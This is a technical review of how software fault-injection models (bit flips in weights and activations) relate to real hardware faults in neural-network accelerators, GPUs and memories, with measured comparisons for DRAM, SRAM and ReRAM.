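# Functional fault models of neural networks and the hardware faults they stand for

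## Faults, errors and the levels at which a chip is described

A functional fault model of a neural network describes a hardware fault by its assumed effect on the network's numbers and leaves out the circuit in which the fault occurs. These numbers are mainly weights, which are learned in training, and activations, which each layer computes and passes to the next. Engineers use such models to estimate how often a failing chip would make a network give a wrong answer, for instance in a car that has to recognise pedestrians. The usual method is fault injection, in which a program runs the network normally, runs it again with a bit changed in one weight or activation, and compares the two outputs. This takes little effort because the changed number is stored in an ordinary tensor (the multidimensional array in which software such as PyTorch keeps a network's data) and engineers don't need the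 chip or its design.

A real fault happens in a transistor or a wire, far below the level of the tensor. In software, it may corrupt one number or thousands, produce values that no single changed bit would give, or have no effect. Whether an error written into a tensor stands for a real fault depends on how many values the fault corrupts, which wrong values it produces, how likely each of those errors is, and how long they last.

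### One multiplication on its way through a chip

*FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) describes a route that weights follow through most digital accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. For a weight in a convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across an image, the accelerator first copies the weight from memory into a buffer on the chip. Sequencing logic later selects the weight and sends it, with its matching activation, to a multiply-accumulate (MAC) unit. On the way, both numbers pass through flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit between clock cycles, so a 16-bit weight occupies sixteen of them at each stage. The MAC unit multiplies the two numbers and adds the product to a running total, the partial sum, in a register called the accumulator. Once the unit has added the last product for that output value, further circuits add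 a constant, apply the layer's non-linear function and write the result to memory, where it becomes an input to the next layer.

One weight takes part in many such multiplications. Fetching data uses energy, so designers make the chip reuse each fetched value as often as possible. A flipped bit in the on-chip buffer corrupts every later output that uses the weight, while a flipped bit in an accumulator corrupts only one. The reuse factor, the largest number of outputs that one flip in a given flip-flop can corrupt, ranges from one to all the outputs of a layer.

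Some flip-flops belong to the control logic and hold no network data. They store, for example, whether a multiplier's result is valid yet or how large the current layer is, and PyTorch has no variables that correspond to them.

### Systolic arrays and GPUs

Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) note in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* that most layers, including convolutional ones, come down to matrix multiplication. The matrices are usually much larger than the hardware can handle at once, so the software cuts them into tiles that the chip processes one after another.

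A systolic array is a grid of MAC units, or processing elements, that pass data to their neighbours each clock cycle. In the array that Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026) studied in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, activations enter on the left and move right, while weights enter at the top and move down. Each element multiplies the activation and weight it receives and adds the product to the partial sum of one output value, which stays in that element. If a bit flips in the register that passes the activation along, the wrong value moves right and can corrupt the sum in every element it reaches.

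The directions in which data move through the array vary between designs. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) simulated an 8×8 array in which the weights moved from left to right. Faults in the weight registers of the first columns reached the layer's output most often, because the wrong weight then passed through most of the row and was more likely to be multiplied by at least one nonzero activation.

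A graphics processing unit (GPU) divides the same multiplication among thousands of threads, each of which computes a small part of an output tile. The threads run on streaming multiprocessors, blocks of the chip with many arithmetic units, a register file and some shared memory. Each multiprocessor groups its threads into warps of 32 that execute the same instruction together. Newer GPUs also have tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices directly. All the threads of a warp share one scheduler, so a single fault in it can corrupt the results of all 32. A systolic array has no such scheduler, so an error pattern from one kind of chip may not fit the other.

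### Physical causes

A fault is a physical disturbance or defect, and an error is a wrong value that it produces in data or control signals. A failure occurs when "the delivered service deviates from the correct service", a definition that *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) takes from earlier work on dependable computing. A neutron that flips a bit in a flip-flop causes a fault, the resulting wrong sum in the accumulator is an error, and if the car then fails to detect a pedestrian, that is a failure. Researchers use these terms loosely. For example, He and colleagues write "transient errors" for what are called transient faults here.

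Transient faults disturb a value once and leave the circuit undamaged. An atmospheric neutron that strikes a transistor can flip a bit in a memory cell or set off a current spike in the logic, and the spike does harm only if a flip-flop stores the wrong level. Alpha particles from the chip's packaging have similar effects. Another cause is voltage droop, a brief fall in the supply voltage produced by the interaction of circuit and workload. It delays signals, so a flip-flop may store the old value or a wrong one.

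*Estimating the Failures and Silent Errors Rates of CPUs Across ISAs* (Gizopoulos, Papadimitriou and Chatzopoulos, 2023) lists manufacturing defects, damage from overheating or electrical overload, and wear as causes of permanent faults. The usual model of a permanent fault is the stuck-at fault, in which a wire is fixed at 0 or 1. Such a fault does not corrupt every calculation, because a wire stuck at 0 has no effect when its correct value is 0.

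An error can last much longer than its cause. A particle strike is over almost at once, but if it flips a bit of a weight stored in memory, the weight stays wrong until something overwrites it, perhaps for thousands of inferences (runs of the trained network). The same flip in a pipeline register, a row of flip-flops between two stages of the arithmetic, may last a single clock cycle.

Bit flips and stuck-at faults are themselves simplifications. *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* (Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) warns that the two models do not cover the newer fault mechanisms of very small transistors, such as delayed signals, broken lines and bridges between wires. Researchers still use them for practical reasons. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses stuck-at faults partly because commercial simulators generally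 do not support the more precise models. It also argues that most local defects reach the output by the same paths, though it acknowledges that some would produce wider error patterns.

### Number formats and the position of a bit

The harm a flipped bit does depends on its position in the number. The 32-bit floating-point format FP32 has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that store a whole number e, and 23 mantissa bits that give the binary digits m after the point. For ordinary values, the number is (−1)^s × 1.m × 2^(e−127). Counting from 0 at the least significant bit, the exponent occupies bits 23 to 30 in FP32 and bits 10 to 14 in the 16-bit format FP16. Many networks on accelerators instead use 8-bit integers (int8), which range from −128 to 127. The software multiplies each integer by a fixed scale to recover the real value.

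| Number before the flip | Bit that flips | Number after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in FP32 | 0, last mantissa bit | about 0.50000006 |
| 0.5 in FP32 | 22, first mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| 0.5 in FP32 | 23, lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| 0.5 in FP32 | 30, highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 0.5 in FP32 | 31, sign | −0.5 |
| 5 in int8 | 0, lowest bit | 4 |
| 5 in int8 | 6, highest bit below the sign | 69 |
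| 5 in int8 | 7, sign | −123 |

A single bit flip can change an int8 value by at most 128 steps of its scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit of an FP32 value can change it far more, and a result of 10^38 makes the other terms in a sum negligible. The effect also depends on whether the bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In 4.0 that bit is already 1, so flipping it leaves a number close to zero, which may do little harm.

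Ahmadilivani and colleagues found in simulations of an FP32 tensor core that the largest errors came mostly from corrupted exponent fields. An experimenter who picks one of the 32 bits at random assumes that real faults reach all positions equally often, which may not be true of the circuit.

### Masking, silent corruption and error-correcting codes

Many faults are masked, meaning that they have no effect on the result. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos (2021), in *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack*, distinguish masking in hardware from masking in software. In hardware, a processor may read a corrupted register for an instruction it has started early on a guess, then discard the result when the guess proves wrong, so the error never reaches the program. In software, the error reaches the program, but the program overwrites the value or doesn't use it. In a neural network, an activation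 of zero cancels the effect of a wrong weight, and a small change in the last layer often leaves the highest-scoring label unchanged.

Without masking, the program may crash, hang or raise an error that the system cannot correct, all of which are detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs). Otherwise it finishes normally but gives a wrong output without warning, which is silent data corruption (SDC). For neural networks, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues divide SDCs into tolerable ones, which change the output numbers but not the classification or detection, and critical ones, which change the classification or detection. The criterion for a tolerable SDC depends on the task. In a study by He and colleagues, image classifiers had to give the same top label as in the fault-free run, but a translation or object-detection output was acceptable if its quality score stayed within 10% of the fault-free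 score, or within 20% under a looser criterion. Critical-error rates from different studies are comparable only if the criteria match.

Chips protect much of their memory with extra bits. The simplest scheme, parity, adds one bit that makes the number of ones even. A single flipped bit makes the number odd, which shows that an error occurred but not where. Error-correcting codes (ECC) add several check bits, each computed from a different subset of the data bits, and the pattern of mismatches identifies the flipped bit. The common variety, SECDED, corrects any single flipped bit in a word and detects any two.

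On the GPUs that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues (2022) tested, ECC covered the register file, shared memory and caches. It could cut the error rate by an order of magnitude, but it had no effect on errors from unprotected units. Fernandes dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2021) had already pointed out in *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection* that single and double bit flips accurately represent faults in memory, which ECC can easily protect. The remaining faults come from arithmetic and control circuits, and bit flips describe their effects much less accurately.

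### From the neutron beam to the tensor

Researchers can place a fault at six levels, from the physical chip up to the network's own variables. Working at a higher level is faster but leaves out more of the hardware.

In a physical test, the experimenter puts a working chip in a beam of neutrons and counts wrong outputs and crashes. The beam reaches every circuit in its path, including those that software cannot access, but the experimenter sees only the final output and cannot tell where a particle struck. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues (2022) used a beam about eight orders of magnitude stronger than the natural neutron flux and still tested each network for at least 24 hours. Testing many inputs this way is impractical. Ahmadilivani and colleagues calculate that one hour of beam for each of the 50,000 images in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, would take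 about 5.7 years.

**Gate level.** The chip is described as individual logic gates and wires. A simulator computes their signals and can fix any one wire at 0 or 1. Tung and colleagues did this for a data-centre GPU cut down to two streaming multiprocessors. Running their 63 small test programs took more than three million simulator hours. Outsiders can rarely repeat such work because manufacturers do not publish gate-level descriptions of their GPUs.

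**Register-transfer level (RTL).** An RTL description gives the chip's registers and the logic between them, cycle by cycle, so faults can be injected into any flip-flop. Ruospo and colleagues cite a simulation time of about 25 minutes for one inference of a seven-layer network. *Thales* (2022) reports that flipping every bit of every flip-flop in every cycle of one small 7×7 convolution layer took 2.629 billion simulations and 216,000 CPU hours. According to *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024), the computation required makes a full assessment of a deep network impractical at RTL or below.

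The other obstacle is getting access to a chip's RTL. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports injections into the RTL of NVIDIA's H100, a GPU widely used to train language models. In 2021, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues had to use the only open RTL model of a GPU, which was of NVIDIA's much older G80 architecture.

**Microarchitecture.** A simulator at this level models caches, register files and buffers as storage, and the remaining logic by its behaviour. Gizopoulos and colleagues put it at two orders of magnitude faster than RTL simulation, which is fast enough to run realistic programs with an operating system. The method suits faults in storage. It is weaker for faults in a GPU's scheduler and pipelines, because their simulated form may not resemble the real circuit. Tonetto and colleagues note that microarchitectural models of systolic arrays lack the pipeline registers and control signals.

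**Instruction level.** A tool such as NVBitFI changes the result of a machine instruction while the network runs on a real GPU. It can inject faults into the registers that a program uses, but not into the scheduler. The instrumentation adds overhead, and Tonetto and colleagues quote an average of 68% for LLTFI, a tool of this class.

**Application level.** The tool changes weights or activations inside the deep learning framework. *MRFI* (2023) reports that a single injection with one such tool, PyTorchFI, adds negligible run time, while hardware-level methods take tens to thousands of times the normal run time. Users can inspect every layer, but the tool does not model the circuit.

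RTL simulation spends much of its time on parts of the chip that have nothing to do with the fault under study. Tonetto and colleagues timed simulations of the first convolution layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on an 8×8 array. Simulating the complete chip took an hour and 16 minutes, while simulating the array alone took 5.86 seconds.

### Two vulnerability factors and the failure rate

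The architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) of a hardware structure is the probability that a fault in it changes the program's outcome. For a classifier, researchers usually count changes to the top label. Multiplied by the rate at which faults occur, it gives a failure rate:

FIT(structure) = AVF × FIT(one bit) × number of bits

FIT stands for failures in time, the expected number of failures per billion device hours. He and colleagues used a raw rate of 600 FIT per megabyte of flip-flops for particle-induced faults, so a megabyte with an AVF of 1% would contribute 6 FIT. The strictest automotive safety level allows less than 10 FIT for the entire chipset of a self-driving car, and He and colleagues allotted less than 0.2 FIT of that to the flip-flops of their accelerator. Without protection, the flip-flops came out above 9.5 FIT.

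The program vulnerability factor (PVF) is the corresponding probability for faults that start in a place the software can see, such as a program register or a tensor. It therefore ignores any masking by the hardware. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos showed on ordinary processors that PVF may not even rank programs correctly by vulnerability, which is the least that researchers who use it hope for. In one comparison, a sorting program was almost twice as vulnerable as a hashing program to faults that started in the hardware, but almost half as vulnerable to faults that started in the software. They attribute this to differences in how programs use the hardware, which change the mix of errors that reaches the software.

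Tonetto and colleagues measured both factors for ten int8 image classifiers, injecting nearly 42 million faults. The average PVF was 2.98%, and the average AVF, which covered only faults in the array's registers, was 0.55%. The PVF was 1.6 times the AVF for GoogLeNet but about eleven times for the small vision transformer DeiT-T, so a constant correction would not close the gap. The two factors also ranked the networks differently. DeiT-T had the highest PVF of the ten, at 9.95% against 2.67% for MobileNetV2, but its AVF was slightly lower than MobileNetV2's, at 0.91% against 1.00%.

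Detailed hardware models can also give different results. Ahmadilivani and colleagues described a small FP32 tensor core at four levels of abstraction and obtained AVFs of 64% from logic simulation, 5.3% from emulation of a gate-level description, 87% from a structural model and about 33% from an abstract graph. They attribute the difference between simulation and emulation to the number of storage elements in each description. An AVF is a share of the faults that the experimenter chose to inject, so it can differ greatly between two campaigns that inject faults into different sets of flip-flops, even for the same kind of circuit.

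## What flipping a bit in a weight or activation assumes

Application-level injection needs only a trained network, some test inputs and a few lines of code. The code flips a randomly chosen bit of a randomly chosen value in a tensor and compares the network's output with that of a fault-free run. Researchers repeat this thousands of times and report either the share of runs that gave a wrong answer or the average loss of accuracy. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (Huang, Xue et al., 2022) describes injection into weights and neurons as the most widely adopted kind of fault simulation.

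### Ares, TensorFI and PyTorchFI

Weights do not change while a network runs, so a tool can edit the stored tensor beforehand. Activations exist only during the run, so the tool has to intercept them between layers.

*Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool of the same name for Keras, a library for building neural networks. The tool first converts the network's numbers to a fixed-point format, which has a set number of bits before and after the binary point. The user then chooses which tensors to corrupt and sets a bit error rate, the probability that any one bit is wrong. Ares picks the positions of the errors uniformly at random. Corrupting weights adds no run time, but corrupting activations requires extra tensor operations, which slowed the networks by a factor of less than 3.5.

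TensorFlow, another such library, represents a network as a graph of operators, such as convolutions and additions, and does not let users change the graph after they build it. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) therefore copies the graph and lets each operator in the copy corrupt its own output. The tool can flip a bit in one or all of the output's numbers, or replace numbers with zeros or random values, but it leaves the stored weights correct. The copied operators run in Python, so a run with an injected fault took about 22 to 132 times as long as a run with injection switched off, but 10,000 injections usually took only three to four hours.

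PyTorch lets users attach functions called hooks, which run when a layer finishes and can change its output before the next layer reads it. Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues' *PyTorchFI* uses hooks to alter activations, and edits weights before the network runs. The tool changed run times by less than 10 milliseconds. In their main reliability experiment, they flipped one random bit of one random activation per inference in six int8 image classifiers, using only images that the network classified correctly without a fault. Slightly under 1% of more than 107 million injections changed the top label.

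### One flip per run or a fixed error rate

Mahmoud and colleagues put exactly one flip into each run, and TensorFI has a mode that does the same. The result is the probability of a wrong answer given that one error has occurred. How often errors occur has to come from elsewhere, for example from a measured FIT rate. If a share q of n runs goes wrong, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

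so 10,000 injections fix a rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points.

The usual alternative is to let every bit flip independently with the same probability p, the bit error rate. A network with N values of b bits each then contains N × b × p flips on average, and the experimenter raises p until accuracy falls. Reagen and colleagues did this with the weights of six networks. In a 16-bit format, the image classifier VGG16 kept its full accuracy only up to a rate of 4 × 10^−9, while LeNetCNN, a small network that reads handwritten digits, kept its accuracy up to 6 × 10^−6. Most of this 1,500-fold difference comes from size, since VGG16 has about 135 million weights and LeNetCNN has 600,000. At their limits, VGG16 contained roughly nine flipped bits and LeNetCNN roughly 58. The bit error rate is a sensible measure for memory faults, because a larger memory collects more flips, but it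 is a poor measure of how well a network tolerates any one error.

How faults are injected can change how resilient a network appears. Chen and colleagues found that a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, gave wrong answers in less than 1% of runs with one fault each, making it the most resilient program in that test. The rate rose to about 38% when every type of operator received a fault.

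The effect of a bit flip also depends on the number format. Huang and colleagues compare two published experiments in which accuracy began to fall at bit error rates of 10^−7 and 10^−5. They consider both results correct and attribute the difference mainly to how each team converted the numbers. Reagen and colleagues saw the same effect within one network, which tolerated a bit error rate ten times higher in an 8-bit format than in a 16-bit format. The 16-bit format covered a wider range of values than the network needed, so a flip in a high bit could produce a larger error.

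The average error rate can also be much higher than the typical one. Across 100 random fault patterns at a bit error rate of 10^−3, LeNetCNN misclassified a mean of 12.2% of images but a median of 6.8%, because a few bad patterns raised the mean.

### Six premises about the chip

Bit-flip experiments measure how a network behaves with a given set of wrong values. The results apply to a chip only if it produces such values about as often, which requires six assumptions. Researchers seldom list these, but Khoshavi, Broyles and Bi (2020) state theirs unusually openly in *A Survey on Impact of Transient Faults on BNN Inference Accelerators*. They studied binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only one or two bits, on a reconfigurable chip. They spread faults uniformly over space and time, disregarded the control logic, and assumed that the processor, main memory and memory bus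 resist faults.

**Every weight and activation is equally likely to suffer a fault.** This would be true of a chip that keeps all these values in one uniform memory for the whole run. It is false when some values spend longer than others in vulnerable circuits, and *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) argues that the probabilities differ. Fault-injection tools do not always sample values evenly either. In its single-fault mode, TensorFI picks one operator at random and then corrupts a number in its output. The operator that selects the highest-scoring label outputs one number per image, yet it is as likely to receive the fault as a convolution that outputs thousands. Faults in the label-selecting operator changed the answer nearly every time.

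**Flipping a bit assumes that the wrong value reaches every output that depends on it.** When a tool edits a weight, the network uses the wrong weight throughout the layer. The same happens on a chip if the bit flips in memory before the first read and every later read returns the wrong value. If the bit flips further along, in a register that feeds a single multiplier, the rest of the chip still has the correct weight, so the simulation overstates the damage. The reuse of weights can make a large difference. Reagen and colleagues suggest it as the reason activations in their two largest networks tolerated error rates up to 50 times higher than weights did. For activations, the assumption fits a buffer that holds a layer's finished output until the next layer has read it. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) adds that a changed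 output value can also represent a fault in the unit that computed it.

**Errors are single flips, or independent of one another.** Weak memory cells scattered at random over a chip would behave this way, as would rare particle strikes that each upset one cell. But one particle can upset several neighbouring cells, and this becomes more common as transistors shrink. Khoshavi and colleagues therefore compared single flips with bursts of eight bits. With 50 faults in the activations of one binarised network, single flips lowered accuracy by 2.4% and bursts by 4.7%. The bursts flipped eight times as many bits but less than doubled the loss, so multiplying the single-flip loss by eight would have overestimated it. In the network's weights, both kinds of fault changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

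Flipping bits only in weights or activations assumes that faults in control logic do not matter, because no tensor holds the control signals. This assumption would hold for a chip with well-protected control circuits, or for one whose faults nearly all occur in data memory. Khoshavi and colleagues justify it by citing earlier work that found control logic less sensitive to soft errors (transient faults). But a low fault rate is not enough to justify the assumption, since a single wrong control signal may corrupt many outputs.

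**A fault never crashes the system.** This assumption is plausible for a simple accelerator whose vulnerable memory contains only network data, with no instructions or addresses, but it poorly describes a GPU that runs a large software system. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) injected random single-bit faults into the processor state of such systems, using self-driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. Silent corruption led to wrong driving commands in 1.93% of cases, and the software recovered from all of them. In 7.35% of cases the operating system crashed or the program hung. Application-level tools can detect some milder failures. For instance, the extension of PyTorchFI by Gräfe and colleagues records when a calculation produces infinity or an invalid number. But changing a number in a tensor will not reproduce a fault that crashes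 the operating system.

**The error lasts as long as the person running the simulation chooses.** The tool by Gräfe and colleagues can keep a weight fault for one image, one batch of images or a whole pass through the test data. The whole pass fits a device that loads its weights once and then runs for hours, while one image fits a device that reloads them from protected memory each time. Reagen and colleagues chose lasting faults partly because they considered them harsher, which would make their results a lower limit on the errors a network can tolerate. That is reasonable if only duration differs, but it does not cover a transient fault that corrupts more values at once.

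Reagen and colleagues tested Ares on hardware that comes close to meeting all six premises. They ran a three-layer digit classifier on a fabricated accelerator and lowered the supply voltage of the memory that held its weights until bits began to fail. Counters on the chip recorded the bit error rate, and Ares simulated independent random flips at the same rate. The simulated and measured classification errors differed by 12% on average. Inputs, activations and outputs had no bit errors. The experiment is good evidence that random flips can model faults in stored weights, at least in a small network, but it did not test faults in arithmetic or control circuits.

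### Why researchers still use it

Researchers flip bits in weights or activations, rather than simulate the hardware, mainly because it is faster. Mahmoud and colleagues say their tool cannot model faults in hardware registers directly and can only approximate them by flips in one or more neurons, but they cite a speed advantage of four to six orders of magnitude over low-level simulation. This speed is valuable because there are so many possible faults. Gräfe and colleagues point out that a network with 10 million 16-bit weights has 160 million bits that could flip, not counting activations or different inputs.

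Injecting faults in software also doesn't require a confidential chip design, or even a finished one. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) stress that engineers can do it before a detailed model of the accelerator exists, while they can still change the network or its number format and choose which layers to protect. Reagen and colleagues make a similarly modest case for Ares, as a first-order tool for deciding what to examine in a slower hardware simulation.

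The method is also convenient for controlled comparisons, because Gräfe and colleagues can save the list of injected faults and replay it on a modified network, so that the original and the protected version are tested with the same errors. Reagen and colleagues found that the error rate a layer could tolerate without losing accuracy varied by a factor of up to 2,781 within one network. Findings about sensitive bits are probably the most reliable, because they describe how a given change in a number affects the network's output, whatever circuit caused the change. Rankings of whole networks are less reliable, since they also depend on how often each error occurs. Tonetto and colleagues saw the order of two networks reverse when they moved the faults from software into the hardware.

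*RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) still uses the method, to decide which of two accelerators should run each layer of a network. It selects each number in a tensor independently with a fixed probability, flips one bit of its 16-bit form, and averages the loss of accuracy over 50 trials. With 10% of the numbers corrupted, five image classifiers averaged 57.3% accuracy under the division of layers it chose and 47.5% under one that ignored faults. Flips confined to the lowest four bits had almost no effect.

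These are very high rates. This version of VGG16 has 138 million parameters, so even the lowest probability Debnath and colleagues list, 0.1%, would corrupt about 138,000 of them if applied to all the weights. Of the causes they name, that might fit a chip running at far too low a voltage, but not a single particle strike. The injection procedure also takes a tensor, a probability and a choice of bits, but not the accelerator that runs the layer, so it gives no physical reason why moving a layer from one accelerator to the other should protect it. They present this independence from any architecture as an advantage, and acknowledge that their model omits the electrical behaviour of real faults.

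Researchers who flip bits to simulate faults differ in how much realism they claim. *AFarePart* (2025), which divides networks among accelerators, asserts that flips in quantised numbers accurately capture soft errors, because accelerators typically compute with integers. This argument supports the choice of number format, but it does not establish where errors occur, how many values they corrupt or how long they last. Bires and colleagues flip single bits but say that they are not assessing whether this is realistic, and that real faults may be correlated or affect several bits. To reduce the number of injections needed, they group values on which a given flip has a similar effect and sample most heavily from the groups that are common and hard to predict. This cut the number of injections by a factor of up to 72.1. The technique addresses only sampling error, so a narrow confidence interval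 around a failure rate is not evidence that the simulated faults resemble those in a chip.

### Attacks that choose their bits

Research on deliberate attacks often makes the stronger assumption that an attacker can flip chosen bits. Simulations based on this assumption show how much harm the worst few errors could do, but not whether anyone could cause those errors in a working device or how often accidental faults would cause them. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) observed that the earlier attacks on weights had been evaluated only in simulation and that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet shown them to be practicable with real faults. They also criticised work that overlooked the low-precision numbers common in embedded devices, but they still considered physical attacks on embedded networks a real threat.

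## Memory faults, the case where a corrupted weight fits best

A faulty cell in an unprotected weight memory is the hardware fault that most resembles a tool's edit to a stored weight. Every multiplication that uses the weight gets the wrong value. The error lasts until something overwrites the cell or, if the cell itself is defective, for as long as the chip is in use.

Which cells fail and which way their bits flip is less certain. Random injection assumes that all cells are independent and equally likely to fail. The low-voltage experiment by Reagen and colleagues supported this assumption for one chip. Two later comparisons with measured memories found that it held for some chips but was badly wrong for others.

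### DRAM at reduced voltage and timing

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the usual main memory of computers and GPUs, stores each bit in a cell as charge on a tiny capacitor. The cells form a grid. To read a row, the chip switches on a wire called the wordline, which connects the row's cells to vertical wires called bitlines, and an amplifier on each bitline detects whether the charge means 0 or 1. Manufacturers leave a safety margin in the supply voltage and in the time allowed for each step. In *EDEN*, Koppula, Orosa and colleagues (2019) reduced these margins to save energy and time, and studied how the resulting errors affect neural networks.

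Four statistical models were fitted to the errors measured in eight real memory modules. Each model has a share P of weak cells, which can fail once the margin is gone, and a probability F that a weak cell gives a wrong bit on a given read. The uniform model places the weak cells at random, so its bit error rate is P × F. A rate of 1% can therefore mean that 1% of the cells fail at every read, or that 10% of them fail at one read in ten. In the first case the same weights stay wrong throughout the run, while in the second the set of wrong weights changes between reads.

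The bitline model gives each bitline its own P and F, because amplifiers differ and some bitlines are further from the circuit that selects the row. The wordline model does the same for rows. The data-dependent model places weak cells at random but gives a stored 1 and a stored 0 different chances of failing. In the measurements, a lower voltage caused more flips from 1 to 0, and a shorter activation time caused more flips from 0 to 1.

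Koppula and colleagues then ran LeNet, a small image classifier, with real memory modules from three manufacturers and compared its accuracy with simulations. As they lowered the voltage or shortened the timing, simulations using the uniform model gave very similar accuracy to the real modules. This is good evidence for random flips, but it comes from one small network, because the test equipment could not handle large ones. The uniform model also fitted the errors of these three modules best.

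In simulations of a larger classifier, ResNet101, the pattern of errors strongly affected accuracy. At the same bit error rate, accuracy fell earliest and furthest under the bitline model, especially with FP32 numbers. The highest bits of many values shared a bitline because of how the data were aligned in memory, so a weak bitline damaged all of them. Under the wordline model, the 4-bit version of the network was the least tolerant, because a weak row held many neighbouring values.

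The choice of error model also affected retraining, in which Koppula and colleagues exposed the network to simulated errors so that it learned to tolerate them. With a model that closely matched the memory module, ResNet101 could keep 89% accuracy at more than ten times the original error rate. With a poorly matched model, retraining barely helped. On real DRAM, a retrained LeNet kept its normal accuracy at about 0.25 V below the standard 1.35 V.

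The errors recurred in a stable pattern for days, as long as the temperature stayed within 5°C of the profiling temperature. Such errors resemble permanent faults more than particle strikes, and a tool that draws new random positions for every image misrepresents them even if its average error rate is right.

### Measured errors in low-voltage SRAM

Static random-access memory (SRAM) holds each bit in a small transistor circuit, and accelerators use it for their on-chip buffers. Small manufacturing differences make some cells fail before others when the voltage drops. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, modelled these failures by flipping each bit of every weight independently with probability p. In their model, a cell that fails at one voltage also fails at all lower voltages, which agrees with earlier measurements.

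To test the model, they took maps of failing cells from three real chips and laid the weights of an image classifier over them in order. The classifier had 5.5 million 8-bit weights and sorted small photographs into ten classes, with a test error of 4.3% when no bits failed. They repeated this from several starting positions in each map and averaged the results. The network ran in software, so the experiment tests only the assumed pattern of memory errors.

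| Chip | Failing bits, approximately | Test error with the measured pattern | Test error with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86% | 23.6% | 11.3% at a rate of 0.5%, 32.1% at 1% |
| 2 | 0.14% | 6.0% | 5.5% at 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 74.0% | 32.1% at 1% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 80.5% | 11.3% at 0.5% |

Random flips predicted the network's error on chip 1 well. They also worked for chip 2 at the low bit error rate, where bit errors of any kind did little harm. But at 1%, the measured pattern on chip 2 caused more than twice the predicted error, and on chip 3 the error was seven times the prediction and close to the 90% expected from guessing. The random results had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points at a rate of 0.5% and 6 points at 1%, far too little to explain these gaps.

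On chip 2, the failing cells lined up in columns. Each row of the map held 128 bits, or sixteen 8-bit weights, so each column held the same bit position of one weight in every row. A bad column could therefore corrupt the highest bit of many weights. Flips from 0 to 1 made up about four fifths of the errors on chips 2 and 3, while chip 1 had a nearly even mix of both directions. The experiment does not separate the effect of the columns from the effect of flip direction.

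A simulated flip always changes the bit, but a stuck-at fault changes it only when the bit should hold the opposite value. The direction of a stuck-at fault matters because the stored bits are not an even mix of zeros and ones. In *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators*, Salami, Unsal and Cristal (2018) found about 6.5 times as many zeros as ones in the registers of an accelerator that reads handwritten digits, so bits stuck at 1 were wrong more often than bits stuck at 0 and did more harm.

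The errors also differed in persistence. Stutz and colleagues assumed that a faulty cell fails every time, which they call the worst case. In their measurements, cells that always failed accounted for about 45% of chip 1's 0.87% error rate, but only about 10% of chip 2's 1% error rate.

The gap between random and measured errors was much smaller for a network trained with random flips and limits on the size of its weights. Its test error was 6.1% with random flips at a rate of 1%, 7.3% with the measured errors of chip 2 at about the same rate, and 8.6% with those of chip 3 at 0.5%. Random flips were thus poor at predicting how an ordinary network would fail on these chips, but useful for training a network to tolerate the measured errors.

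Training on a single measured pattern worked less well. One network trained on the always-failing cells of chip 2 had a test error of 10.8% with that pattern. At a higher voltage only about a sixth of these cells failed, but the error rose to 85.8%, even though the training pattern had included all of those faults. The network had apparently come to depend on the errors it was trained with. A well-matched model did help in *EDEN*, but there Koppula and colleagues tuned a network for one memory module under known conditions, while Stutz and colleagues wanted one that would work on any chip at any voltage.

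### Stuck cells in resistive memory

Resistive memory (ReRAM) stores a number as the conductance of a cell, and some accelerators use it to do arithmetic inside the memory. They apply the inputs as voltages to the rows of a grid of cells. Each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up along each column to give the sums of products that a layer needs. According to the survey *Resistive Neural Hardware Accelerators* (2021), too high a programming current can leave a cell stuck at high or low resistance, and some cells get stuck in between.

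A conductance cannot be negative, so designers usually represent a weight by the difference between two cells. *Improving DNN Fault Tolerance using Weight Pruning and Differential Crossbar Mapping* (2021) describes two ways to do this. The traditional encoding puts positive weights in one cell and negative weights in the other, so 0.3 becomes 0.3 and 0. The alternative lets both cells hold part of the value, for example 0.8 and 0.5. If each cell can hold any value from 0 to 1, the same physical faults give different weights:

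| State of the two cells | Weight if stored as 0.3 − 0 | Weight if stored as 0.8 − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| First cell stuck at 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| First cell stuck at 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second cell stuck at 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Second cell stuck at 1 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

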